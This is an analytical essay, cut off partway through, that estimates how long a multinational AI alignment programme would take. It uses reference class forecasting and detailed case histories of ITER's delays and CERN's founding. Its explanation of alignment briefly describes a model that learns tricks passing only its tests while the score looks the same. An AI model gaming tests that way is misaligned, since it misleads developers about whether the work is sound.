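# What International Science Projects Suggest About the Speed of a Joint AI Alignment Programme

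## What a joint alignment programme would be, and how past projects can forecast its speed

A joint alignment programme is a research effort on AI alignment that several governments fund and direct together, whether at one site or at many. Researchers, governments and AI companies have proposed various forms of it, usually modelled on either CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, or ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France. Guesses about how long such a programme would need vary widely. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), building the international bodies it proposes, including a US-led allied partnership on AI, may take years or decades. A government deciding whether to join would want a narrower range, and the natural way to look for one is to examine the dates and budgets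 of earlier multinational projects.

### Alignment, and why states might share the work

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when those systems are more capable than the people checking them. It is needed because developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour through training rather than by writing rules. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its output scores well on some measure, which is always a stand-in for what the developers want. A model scored on whether its code passes a set of tests may learn to write sound code, or it may learn tricks that work only on those tests, and the score will look the same. The difference tends to appear later, in situations the training did not cover.

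People can catch a good deal of this by reading what a model produces. This check becomes less reliable as models take on work their reviewers could not have done themselves, and the problem is worst for frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Alignment researchers look for methods that would still work in such cases. Some study a model's weights to find out what it is computing, a field called mechanistic interpretability. Others change how models are trained, or write evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour. None of this work requires a facility like a particle accelerator, but much of it needs large models and the computers to run them, and a few companies own most of both.

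*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) offers two arguments for sharing the work among states. The first is that accidents and misuse in one country can hurt people in others, so national rules may not be enough even for the country that passes them. The second is that safety research is a public good, which everyone can use once it exists, so nobody has quite enough reason to pay for it. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, adds that the best security engineers and safety researchers are spread across rival organisations, so each helps only one project, possibly not the one with the most advanced model. He also argues that a single project far ahead of the rest could take its time over a safety problem, which is hard for companies in a close race. This last point, though, is an argument for merging AI development itself, a much larger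 undertaking than sharing safety research.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against a joint laboratory on the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research. It proposes a treaty with red lines, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for international oversight of that general kind in 2026. If the premise is right, a joint programme could run on schedule and still change little, because no company would have to use its findings. This is a serious objection, but it concerns the programme's value more than its speed. An inspectorate would also need tests that work on very capable models, and researchers would have to invent those.

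### Three designs

The "AI Safety Project" that Ho and colleagues describe is the published design closest to a pure research programme. It would have a large supply of computing power, its own engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that built them. It would recruit leading experts in AI and AI safety, and the authors expect its standing and equipment to attract people who would otherwise work on something else. Besides alignment, it would cover dangerous capabilities, misuse and the security of deployed systems. The authors model it on CERN and ITER but note that, unlike them, it need not be intergovernmental. They expect a few actors who already take the risks seriously to start it, such as the US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups. Broad membership would come later, mainly so that other countries recognise the research and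 act on it.

Ho and colleagues identify two drawbacks. A separate institution might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch frontier models being built and where safety expertise is needed anyway. Dual appointments could reduce this problem. Getting access to the models looks harder. Anyone who can study a model closely may be able to copy its weights, imitate it from its outputs, or work out how to rebuild it, so the companies have strong commercial reasons to refuse. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership and dividing up information so that few people see all of it.

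They also observe that different kinds of research need different kinds of access. Researchers can develop evaluations, or attack a model to find its faults, through the same remote connection that paying customers use. Interpretability requires the weights, though perhaps only those of an older and less sensitive model. Part of the work could therefore start sooner, under a light agreement, while lawyers negotiated the rest. Ho and colleagues leave open whether the Project would be the most effective way to do the research.

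*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a body that would both build and study advanced AI models, and would be the only one in the world allowed to build them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.) Member states would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of computing power, and would require cloud providers to block them. The suggested limit is 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. The consortium's staff would first try to match the abilities of existing models, roughly those of GPT-4, with designs they could prove safe, and only then move on to stronger ones. If they could not produce such a proof, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

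The authors concede that centralised, secretive research may well go more slowly than research by many independent groups, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. They also concede that although researchers could work remotely, spreading them out would make secrets harder to keep. Wide membership would weaken security too. They acknowledge that members would have to keep lowering the cap on computing power as better algorithms get more out of each operation. The authors do not consider whether the moratorium is politically feasible. This is the proposal's largest gap for estimating speed, because the consortium has no monopoly until the moratorium is in force.

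Brundage, a co-author of the Ho paper, sketches something in between: a small but growing coalition of companies and countries that would merge their frontier work in stages. They would first design and build highly secure chips and data centres. Next they would pool their safety research and agree on a plan for making AI much more capable while keeping it aligned. They would then carry out the plan and, finally, distribute the resulting systems around the world. Brundage expects the stages to overlap, with early trials of safety measures at each level of capability, but wants as much of the security work as possible done first so that thieves don't benefit from what the members pool. He gives the idea a low "policy readiness level" and thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that companies and governments would find in their own interest.

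These designs require very different amounts of agreement before research can begin. The AI Safety Project needs money, a host and some contracts with companies. Brundage's coalition needs competitors to hand over part of what they compete with, and MAGIC needs something close to a worldwide treaty. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that merging the frontier companies would be far harder than creating a new institution. Its example of a new institution is the AI Office, which the European Union set up fairly smoothly. One example is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible. A joint alignment programme would resemble the AI Safety Project with governments in charge, so a forecast of its speed should not be used as a forecast for a merger of the industry.

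### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

The usual label for all of this, "CERN for AI", hides the differences. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the phrase to a 2017 summit in Geneva, where the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first suggested it in public. Marcus, in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, later spoke of a CERN for AI *safety*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a CERN-like body to coordinate safety research, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, has used the phrase in discussing the lack of a single global institution for safer AI.

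Other proposals use the CERN comparison differently. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a CERN-like facility where all frontier training runs would take place, alongside an agency that would monitor everyone else. The Swiss-launched network ICAIN also uses the comparison. According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), it aims to widen access to AI through shared infrastructure. European versions, such as the Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, combine research on trustworthy AI with industrial policy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) similarly calls for a partnership of "bridge powers" to build frontier models, partly to protect their sovereignty.

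The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". This count is secondhand, from a reply in *A CERN for AI is a distraction* that its author marked as written with the AI model Claude, so the summary deserves some caution. The summary groups the uses of the label into four kinds: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models.

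The summary gives no count of how many of the 17 are about alignment, but the four uses allow a rough estimate. Only the safety institute has something close to alignment as its main purpose, and testing a model is a narrower task than working out how to make it pass. A joint project to build frontier models may include alignment as a condition for going further, as MAGIC and Brundage's coalition do. Alignment is optional for the public counterweight and the European computing plan. The AI Safety Project and Marcus's later version are mainly about safety research, MAGIC and Brundage's coalition include it, and ICAIN has a different purpose.

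The confusion matters for speed because each meaning invites comparison with a different part of CERN's history, or with another project entirely. For example, a laboratory that runs a shared machine for physicists is a poor guide to a body that bans everyone else's machines. BlueDot Impact's *CERN to CERN for AI*, which examines which features of CERN would carry over, warns that the parallel can create a false sense that people already know how to build the AI version.

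### Forecasting from projects that have already finished

Reference class forecasting is a way of predicting how a project will go from how similar projects went, largely ignoring the details of its own plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the late 1970s. They had noticed that people who plan a task by imagining its steps tend to underestimate it, even when they know perfectly well that earlier tasks of the kind ran late. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, later turned the idea into a working procedure with three steps:

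1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of completed projects similar enough to the planned one for their results to forecast its own.
2. Find out how far each of them missed its promised date or budget, and put the results in order.
3. Place the new project in that spread. In practice the planner decides how much risk of being late is tolerable, reads off the matching figure and adds it to the original estimate.

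Suppose ten past projects overran their planned durations by 0, 5, 10, 20, 25, 40, 50, 60, 90 and 150 per cent, and a new project is planned to produce results in five years. Eight of the ten overran by 60 per cent or less, so a planner who wants to be 80 per cent confident of the date adds 60 per cent, which turns five years into eight. Half overran by 25 per cent or less, so a planner content with even odds could promise results in six and a quarter years. The extra 60 per cent is called an uplift. The planner can use it without predicting what will go wrong, by assuming that the new project is about as likely to run into trouble as the old ones were.

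Now suppose that five of the ten projects had to build a large machine, and ran over by 20, 40, 60, 90 and 150 per cent. The other five mostly paid people to do research where they already worked, and ran over by 0, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent. If the planner uses the machine builders as the reference class, the same 80 per cent confidence requires an uplift of 90 per cent, and the five-year plan becomes nine and a half years. With the research projects, it becomes six and a quarter years. The forecasts differ only because the planner chose a different class for the same project.

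That decision is hard for alignment. Brundage's emphasis on secure data centres suggests grouping a programme with projects that build facilities, while the remark in the MAGIC paper that researchers need not relocate suggests the opposite. Because an advocate can get almost any answer by choosing the right precedents, it is more honest to try more than one class and see how much the answers differ.

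Forecasting from a class of past projects has two other weaknesses. In a class of ten, the figure for 80 per cent confidence depends on one or two projects, so a single unusual case can move it by years. A class of completed projects also leaves out those that governments cancelled or never agreed to start, which makes the forecast too optimistic. Five cases, namely ITER, CERN, the International Space Station, the Human Genome Project and the satellite organisation Intelsat, are too few for a reliable distribution, nor were they chosen at random, since at least one is famous for finishing early. They can still show how wide the range is and where the time went.

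### Measuring the cases

An uplift can only be applied to an existing estimate, and Ho and colleagues give no schedule for their AI Safety Project. The forecast must therefore take actual durations from past projects, as well as percentages. Total duration doesn't distinguish a project that negotiates for a decade and then works quickly from one that signs within months and then stalls, so the forecast uses four intervals instead.

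| Interval | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement time | The first serious proposal | A signed agreement that lets joint work begin |
| Set-up time | That agreement | The start of the main work, with staff, site and money in place |
| Time to first result | The start of the main work | The first output that others could use |
| Time to goal | The start of the main work | The aim stated when the project was approved |

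Suppose somebody proposes a programme in January 2027. Governments sign in January 2030, the main work begins in July 2031, outside researchers start using its first evaluation in July 2032, and it reaches its stated aim in July 2039. Its agreement time is three years, its set-up time a year and a half, its time to first result one year and its time to goal eight years. The last two intervals both start when the main work begins, so they overlap and should not be added together. The programme takes twelve and a half years from proposal to goal, but it is of some use to others after five and a half. Because AI moves so quickly, the second number may well matter more.

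Most of the judgement is in choosing the event that starts the agreement clock. By the end of 2026, the clock had run for nine years if the first serious proposal for a joint AI laboratory was Marcus's suggestion in 2017, or a little over three if it was the Ho paper. Each case therefore needs a named starting event, so that readers who disagree can substitute another.

A project's *baseline* is the officially approved scope, cost and schedule against which managers measure it. *Schedule slip* is the time between the date promised for a milestone and the date it was reached or is now expected. *Cost overrun* is the final or current cost minus the estimate at approval, as a share of that estimate, with inflation removed where possible. A baseline can change, which often causes confusion. If managers promise to finish a project in its tenth year, win approval for a new baseline that ends in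 year fifteen, and finish in year sixteen, they can truthfully report a slip of one year, even though the project finished six years later than first promised. The first promise is the fairer test for forecasting, because a government deciding whether to join a new programme has only a first promise to judge by.

The *critical path* is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest possible finish. Suppose a programme needs twelve months to agree with companies on access to their models, then eighteen months to fit out a secure site whose design depends on the companies' demands. Hiring takes fifteen months and can happen at the same time. The main work cannot start before month thirty. Hiring twice as fast would not change that date, but a three-month dispute over access would delay it by three months. Extra money often fails to speed up a late project because it is spent on tasks that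 are not on the critical path.

International projects use two arrangements that national ones mostly don't need. An *in-kind contribution* is a member's share paid in finished components or staff instead of money. For an alignment programme, that might mean time on a national supercomputer or a team of researchers on loan. Governments like this arrangement because the spending stays at home, but it gives the central office less control, since the office cannot move a component's budget to a more urgent task. If a component on the critical path arrives late, every other member has to wait. *Fair return*, or *juste retour*, has a similar political appeal but applies to cash contributions. Each member's industry gets work in proportion to what the member pays, and a parliament can more easily defend a subscription that comes back as contracts. However, the project may have to buy from the second-best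 supplier, or split one job among firms in several countries and then make the pieces fit.

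## ITER, the fusion reactor built by seven members

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction near Saint-Paul-lez-Durance in southern France. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. The reactor is a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vacuum chamber surrounded by magnets. The magnets hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles, away from the chamber walls. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER together. They want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds at a time. By December 2026, 41 years after the first proposal, they had not yet run an experiment on it.

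### From the Geneva summit to the treaty

The first proposal came at the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to develop fusion jointly. *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes the motive as partly diplomatic. The two governments wanted to ease the tension of the arms race, and their knowledge of fusion was roughly equal.

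Joint work on a conceptual design, with Japan and the European Union taking part, began in 1987 and took two years. Engineering design followed from 1992 to 1997, with teams in San Diego, Garching and Naka, according to the timeline in Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*. Then the United States left. Congress doubted the technical basis and thought the machine was too large and too expensive, at about €10 billion. By 2001 the remaining partners had a smaller design at half the price. The United States rejoined in 2003, the same year that China and South Korea joined.

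The partners then spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build. In 2005 they chose the French site, and Japan, whose site had lost, received the right to name the first director-general. India joined in December 2005, and all seven members signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006.

The American departure probably delayed ITER more than the dispute over the site did. Four years passed between the end of the first engineering design and the completion of its cheaper replacement. Some of that time was useful, because the partners ended up with a design they were willing to pay for.

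### Three schedules, compared like with like

The ITER Council, which includes senior officials from every member, approved a schedule in July 2010. By then engineers had finished the detailed design, the cost estimate had risen to around €15 billion, and construction of the buildings was starting. In 2011 the target date for "first plasma", when the machine would first produce a plasma, moved from 2016 to 2019, and a year later it moved to 2020. American officials told GAO that even 2020 was unrealistic, and they planned around 2023.

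A new baseline in 2016 put first plasma in 2025. In October 2020 the project publicly acknowledged that it would miss that date too. In June 2024 its managers gave the Council another baseline, with research starting in 2034. Many headlines reported a delay of nearly ten years, based on the gap between 2025 and 2034.

That subtraction compares two different events. According to ITER Organization's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the 2025 first plasma would have been a brief test in hydrogen at a current of 100 kiloamperes, in a machine that still lacked important parts, and crews would then have gone back to assembling it. The research phase that starts in 2034 is due to use a more complete machine, last 27 months and reach the full current of 15 megaamperes, 150 times that of the cancelled test. Pietro Barabaschi, the director-general since October 2022, called the old first plasma "symbolic".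 He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the technical difference is real.

The fairest milestone to follow is the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that ITER needs for its main goal. All three schedules include this milestone.

| Milestone | Schedule as of April 2014 | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plasma, as a brief machine test | 2020 | 2025 | dropped |
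| Start of research operation | no equivalent | no equivalent | 2034 |
| Deuterium–deuterium operation | not compared | about 2035 | 2035 |
| Full magnetic energy | not compared | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium–tritium operation | 2027 | 2035 | 2039 |

Measured this way, the 2024 baseline added three or four years. But the 2016 baseline had already delayed the deuterium–tritium date by eight years, so that date has slipped twelve years since the 2014 schedule.

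The 2024 dates also depend on money that the members have not fully committed. The ITER Organization's *35th ITER Council Meeting* (2024) reports that the Council supported the overall approach in November 2024. Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* reports that by October 2025 the Council had signalled overall approval of the schedule but had approved the spending profile only to the end of 2028, and that the members' governments still had to agree.

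### How in-kind contributions slow a design change

Members supply about 90 per cent of the machine as finished parts rather than cash, according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). The European Union is responsible for five elevenths of the construction and each of the other six members for one eleventh. The ITER Organization, the central office in France, specifies the parts, keeps the overall schedule and assembles the machine. Each member has a domestic agency, which buys that member's parts from suppliers with its own budget.

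Even single components cross several borders. The divertor, which removes heat and exhaust from the bottom of the chamber, consists of 54 large cassettes. Europe makes the cassette bodies and the inner targets, Japan makes the outer targets, and Russia makes the domes between them. All these parts go to China for integration and then to France.

Suppose engineers at the central office discover that a cooling pipe must be two centimetres wider. The change then goes through several hands:

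1. The central office works out which other parts the wider pipe affects. An essay on ITER's management, Les Rencontres Économiques' *Managing Complexity in Highly Coupled First-of-a-Kind Megaprojects*, stresses that these connections are rarely one-to-one, so a change in one system may spread to several others.
2. It rewrites the requirements for each affected part and sends them to the agencies concerned. Until they arrive, an agency cannot finish its own design or safely order the part.
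3. Each agency renegotiates with its suppliers. Its own government bears the extra cost, so the agency has a reason to argue, and the central office cannot settle the argument with money another member has saved.
4. If the agency's budget for the year is already spent, the work waits for the next one.
5. The assembly crew needs the parts in a certain order. If the pipe is on the critical path, the slowest agency sets the date for everyone.

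In a national project, one manager could instruct all the suppliers. ITER's director-general has to persuade several governments first.

When the members signed the ITER agreement in 2006, American officials believed the design was 80 to 90 per cent complete. They later learned that it was only about 40 per cent complete. A review in 2007 called for extensive changes, and the ITER Organization took much longer than planned to define what it needed from the United States. The American agency therefore bought its parts later and at higher prices. Limited US budgets then delayed the work further. In some years Congress provided less than the administration had requested, and the administration itself planned on no more than $225 million a year.

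The agencies also had trouble coordinating their schedules. GAO found that the international schedule did not account for known delays, including a 30-month delay in preparing the site, so the US Department of Energy could not set reliable dates for its own deliveries. The department had planned to set a baseline for the American share in fiscal year 2007, but by 2014 it was aiming for late 2015.

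A more recent change came after factories had started work. The 2024 baseline replaces beryllium with tungsten on the first wall, the surface that faces the plasma. Tungsten melts at a much higher temperature and is more relevant to future power plants. But the wall panels sit on steel shield blocks, and suppliers had already finished more than half of the blocks. Engineers are making the panels thicker or thinner to fit them, while they test the new material and factories keep making other parts of the wall. A national project that changed materials this late would have much the same problem, though with fewer parties to consult.

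Sharing the work also had an advantage, because the members could build up several supply chains at once. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of the niobium–tin strand used in the reactor's most demanding magnets. Nine suppliers, working through six domestic agencies, delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years, with a peak of 100 tonnes a year. One rich country might have managed the same expansion.

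### Why nobody can state the total cost

The method of payment also makes ITER's total cost hard to know. The members give each part an agreed value in "ITER units of account", a virtual currency, and use those values to divide the work fairly. A member's actual spending on a part depends on its wages, suppliers and mistakes. Most members don't have to publish that amount, according to ITER Organization's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*. The extra €5 billion announced in 2024 covers only the central organisation's additional costs, and the members were still reviewing it at the time.

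Published totals therefore differ widely. *ITER Magnet Milestone Tests Fusion's Construction Supply Chain*, from ENR, gives the European Commission's figure of about €22 billion and outside estimates as high as $65 billion, which ITER officials dispute. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before. Europe's contribution cannot exceed the total cost, so the two European figures must count different things.

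Scaling up from one member's spending does not give a reliable total cost for ITER. The members' percentage shares are based on agreed values, so the method works only if every member pays the same price for the same value of work. If Europe's 45.46 per cent share costs €25.8 billion, the whole would cost about €57 billion. The American share is 9.09 per cent, and the 2013 US estimate of $3.915 billion implies a total of about $43 billion.

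The cost overrun for ITER as a whole is just as hard to state. The early estimate of about $5 billion was made mainly to settle each member's share, and GAO warns that it is not comparable to an ordinary construction estimate. The overrun is clearer for the American portion. In 2005 the Department of Energy expected to spend $1.122 billion and finish in 2013. By August 2013 it expected to finish in 2033 and spend $3.915 billion, about 250 per cent more before adjusting for inflation.

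### The management review of 2013–14

The ITER Agreement requires an outside assessment of ITER's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the third assessment with the physicist Charles Shank and the former deputy energy secretary T. J. Glauthier, according to Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014). The Council received their report in October 2013. The public learned of the report in 2014, after somebody leaked the executive summary to the *New Yorker*.

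The reviewers warned in their summary that "the project is in a malaise and could drift out of control". They described weak leadership that lacked urgency and a central staff that did not treat the domestic agencies' success as its own. They also found that senior managers had insisted on keeping the official schedule after their own staff had worked out more realistic ones, and that staff could not openly challenge it. The members were therefore coordinating their work around dates that people inside the project did not believe.

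The reviewers made 11 recommendations, including a new director-general, fewer senior managers, a realistic schedule, a simpler bureaucracy and stronger systems engineering (the work of making all the parts function together). They urged the Council to act like a board of directors. *ITER Council approves actions to improve project management* (ITER Organization, 2014) records that the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation in February 2014.

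Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that the Council chair, Robert Iotti, promised that spring to find a successor to the director-general, Osamu Motojima, by the end of the year and to cut the number of senior managers by at least half. The central office and the agencies agreed on ways to cooperate better. Motojima said that nationality had sometimes prevented him from appointing the best person to a key post. Iotti replied that Motojima had always had the power to do so but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. By both accounts, nationality was influencing appointments.

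Bernard Bigot succeeded Motojima, and the new baseline followed in 2016. Parts reached the site, and assembly began in 2020. But the reforms did not solve the problem. The 2016 baseline failed within a few years, and performance against schedule remained poor until 2023. An Indian team had raised many of the same complaints in 2011, so the project had already had a chance to act on them.

### Sorting the causes

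ITER's managers blame the latest delay on several causes. Nobody has published a breakdown of how many years each one added, but the dates allow a rough estimate. Deuterium–tritium operation has slipped twelve years since the 2014 schedule, and eight of those years were already in the 2016 baseline. The pandemic, the repairs to major components and the French regulator's intervention all came later, so they cannot explain those eight years. Coordination, novel engineering and over-optimistic planning must account for most of them.

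The pandemic closed some suppliers' factories, delayed shipping and made it hard for inspectors to visit. This would have disrupted any large project, but ITER was more exposed than most because it had suppliers on three continents.

Faulty components set the project back seriously. Crews must weld the vacuum vessel together from nine sectors, but the edges of some sectors were the wrong shape, so workers had to add metal to them and machine them again. Inspectors also found leaks in a thermal shield, one of the cold panels that protect the magnets from heat. Corrosion had cracked its cooling pipes, and because removing the cracks was impractical, the project replaced the pipes entirely. Core assembly restarted only in September 2024.

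In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. Barabaschi later listed regaining the regulator's trust among his main reforms. According to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), the regulator had agreed by June 2026 to exempt the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which the Council expects to save time and money.

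The effects of novelty are harder to separate from those of coordination. ITER's largest magnet system, the coils around the chamber, has a cold mass of more than 6,000 tonnes. When the 2024 baseline came out, the record was 370 tonnes, held by a magnet system at CERN. A single country building such a machine would also have met many unpleasant surprises. Barabaschi nevertheless puts "organizational complexity and political compromises" first among the things that drove up ITER's cost, ahead of technical complexity. In *ITER* (Barabaschi, 2026), a set of slides for a symposium in Tokyo, he adds that the project could have been faster and cheaper, and recommends avoiding "problematic sharing of deliveries".

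GAO's analysis of the American share gives the only detailed breakdown in money. Between the top of the 2008 range, $2.2 billion, and the 2013 estimate of $3.915 billion, these amounts changed:

| Cause | Change, $ million |
|---|---|
| Better knowledge of what the parts would cost | +770 |
| Larger reserves for risk | +681 |
| Delays, both international and from US funding limits | +544 |
| Higher cash payments to the ITER Organization | +348 |
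| Additional hardware | +39 |
| Earlier allowance for cost growth, no longer included | −667 |
| Net increase | +1,715 |

Delay accounts for a little under a quarter of the increases, before subtracting the old allowance. This share understates the cost of poor coordination, because the larger reserves partly cover the risks of a longer schedule and the higher cash payments include the cost of keeping central staff for longer. Even so, the biggest item arose because officials had committed to building things before they knew the cost.

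Most likely, the two problems made each other worse. Engineers building the first machine of its kind will find that some parts don't work as planned. Each time this happened at ITER, the project was slow to change the design, and the schedule left little room for surprises. One project is not enough to show whether having more partners generally means more delay.

### The recovery since 2023

ITER has performed much better under its latest management. Barabaschi reorganised the central office, renegotiated assembly contracts and tightened control over design changes. Les Rencontres Économiques' essay attributes much of the improvement to better management of the connections between parts, and to schedules with some slack. It argues that an extremely tight schedule usually slows a project like this, because one late component disrupts many later tasks and people become reluctant to report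 problems.

The evidence for the recovery comes mostly from two indices, which the ITER Organization's *Managing ITER's progress* explains. Both use *earned value*, the budgeted value of the work completed so far. *Planned value* is the budgeted value of the work that should have been complete by the same date, and *actual cost* is what the completed work cost.

Schedule performance index (SPI) = earned value ÷ planned value

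Cost performance index (CPI) = earned value ÷ actual cost

For both indices, a result above 1 is good. Barabaschi reported an SPI of 1.03 and a CPI of 1.15 for January 2024 to December 2025. If the baseline called for €1,000 million of work in those two years, an SPI of 1.03 would mean that the project completed work budgeted at €1,030 million, 3 per cent more than planned. A CPI of 1.15 would mean that this work cost €1,030 million divided by 1.15, or about €896 million, which is about 13 per cent less than budgeted.

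Three per cent of two years is only about three weeks. The index averages over the whole construction project, so a project can score well on it while the critical path falls behind. At ITER, the critical path is doing better than the average. The Council identified it in November 2025 as the assembly of the nine sector modules, each of which combines a piece of the vacuum vessel with its shield and two magnet coils, according to ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025). Crews lowered the seventh module into place on 25 and 26 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) cites an estimate that this was about six months ahead of the 2024 baseline, and reports that the last two modules are expected by spring or early summer 2027.

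None of this makes up for the earlier delay, because planned value comes from the current baseline. If deuterium–tritium operation starts in 2039 as planned, the project can report an SPI of 1, even though that is four years after the date in the 2016 baseline and twelve after the one before it. For the same reason, the rise in SPI from about 0.6 before 2023 to 1.03 reflects both faster work and a more achievable plan. The CPI has a similar weakness, since a generous budget is easier to stay within.

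The amount of work completed is better evidence of real improvement. ITER completed 30 per cent more work in 2024 than in any earlier year. According to Les Rencontres Économiques' essay, its earned value in 2025 was more than double that of any year before 2023. A relaxed schedule alone could not produce those increases.

The recovery now faces a shortage of money. The Council's public statement of 26 June 2026 praised the project's execution and did not mention cuts. Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026) reports that, at the same meeting, the Council told the director-general to reduce costs and staff. This is a protest letter from an EU staff union, so its judgements are partisan, but it gives a detailed account of internal messages. The messages contain forecasts of a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of annual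 income, and a cut of 6 to 8 per cent in posts. The ITER Organization (2026) reported 1,092 staff at the end of 2025, so the cut would be roughly 65 to 87 jobs.

Managers also planned to defer work on about twenty systems to save some €200 million in payments by the end of 2028. They mostly chose tasks that were off the critical path or had time to spare, and hoped to catch up before 2029, so the project may still meet its 2034 date. But the project was ahead of schedule and under budget when this happened, which suggests that good management cannot fully protect a joint programme from its members' finances.

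### ITER's four intervals

ITER's set-up time depends on what counts as its main work. If the main work is the experiments, set-up runs from 2006 to 2034. The more useful choice is the construction of the machine, which has taken most of the members' money and effort. On that measure, set-up ended when building work started in 2010.

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement time | Geneva summit, November 1985 | ITER Agreement, November 2006 | 21 years |
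| Set-up time | ITER Agreement, November 2006 | Start of building construction, 2010 | about 4 years |
| Time to first result | Start of building construction, 2010 | Start of research operation, due in 2034 | about 24 years |
| Time to goal | Start of building construction, 2010 | Deuterium–tritium operation, due in 2039 | at least 29 years |

The last two figures are forecasts. Time to goal is a minimum because the reactor can reach the tenfold power gain only after deuterium–tritium operation begins. The same interval was 17 years under the schedule in force in 2014, so the current forecast is about 70 per cent longer.

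The time to first result would be shorter if by-products counted. By late 2025, some 15 years after construction began, ITER was releasing its simulation software to other fusion researchers. The time to agreement also depends heavily on what counts as agreement. The members took 21 years after the summit to sign a treaty to build the reactor, but they were designing it together within about two years, by 1987.

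## CERN, from its founding to the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's history is evidence for both a fast programme and a slow one. Its founding countries went from a public proposal to a signed agreement in a little over two years, whereas ITER's members took 21 years to get from a summit to a treaty. Less than eight years after signing, CERN's founders were running the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. But the laboratory later took 28 years to get from its first workshop on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to the discovery that justified the machine.

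### The founding, 1949 to 1959

CERN began as a proposal at a conference on European culture in Lausanne in December 1949. Raoul Dautry, the head of the French atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie calling for a research institution that several European states would jointly fund. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, describes how physicists and politicians needed each other. The physicists wanted machines that no single European country would buy, and the politicians wanted something to show for European unity. Nuclear research attracted public money but also secrecy, so the founders chose high-energy physics, which was close to nuclear energy but did not involve weapons.

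In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, put a resolution to UNESCO's general conference in Florence. It authorised UNESCO to help set up regional laboratories but provided almost no money. Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, got started with about $10,000 from Italy, France and Belgium. He picked physicists himself, rather than following the usual procedure of asking governments to appoint official experts, and the physicists reported to him personally. Government delegates already had a complete plan when they first met in December 1951, and eleven governments signed an agreement in Geneva on 15 February 1952.

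That agreement did not create a laboratory. It created a provisional council to plan one, which the consultants expected to take 12 to 18 months and cost at most $250,000. The small sum made the next steps quick:

1. Enough parliaments ratified the agreement within three months. A government that had signed and promised a contribution could take full part even before its own parliament had voted.
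2. The council met in May 1952 and appointed senior officers, who hired their own staff. Most worked part-time from their home countries. Separate groups designed a large accelerator, a smaller one and the laboratory around them, while a fourth, under Niels Bohr in Copenhagen, began theoretical research and training at existing institutes.
3. In October 1952 the council chose Geneva over sites near Copenhagen, Paris and Arnhem. The partners in ITER were deadlocked over the same kind of choice for 18 months.
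4. Twelve states signed the permanent convention on 1 July 1953, and their parliaments took another 15 months to ratify it. The council spent those months moving staff to Geneva, commissioning drawings and preparing contracts.

Excavation at CERN's site began on 17 May 1954, four months before the organisation legally existed. According to CERN's *1954*, the organisation came into being on 29 September, after France and Germany had ratified its convention. By then it had 120 staff.

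If ratification had failed, most of this work would have been wasted. But the council had spent only about 3.7 million Swiss francs since May 1952, roughly 3 per cent of the 130 million that planners expected the first seven years to cost. If the groups had waited for the convention to take effect, they would have started designing about two and a half years later. The early start probably saved somewhat less time than that, because not all of the work was on the critical path.

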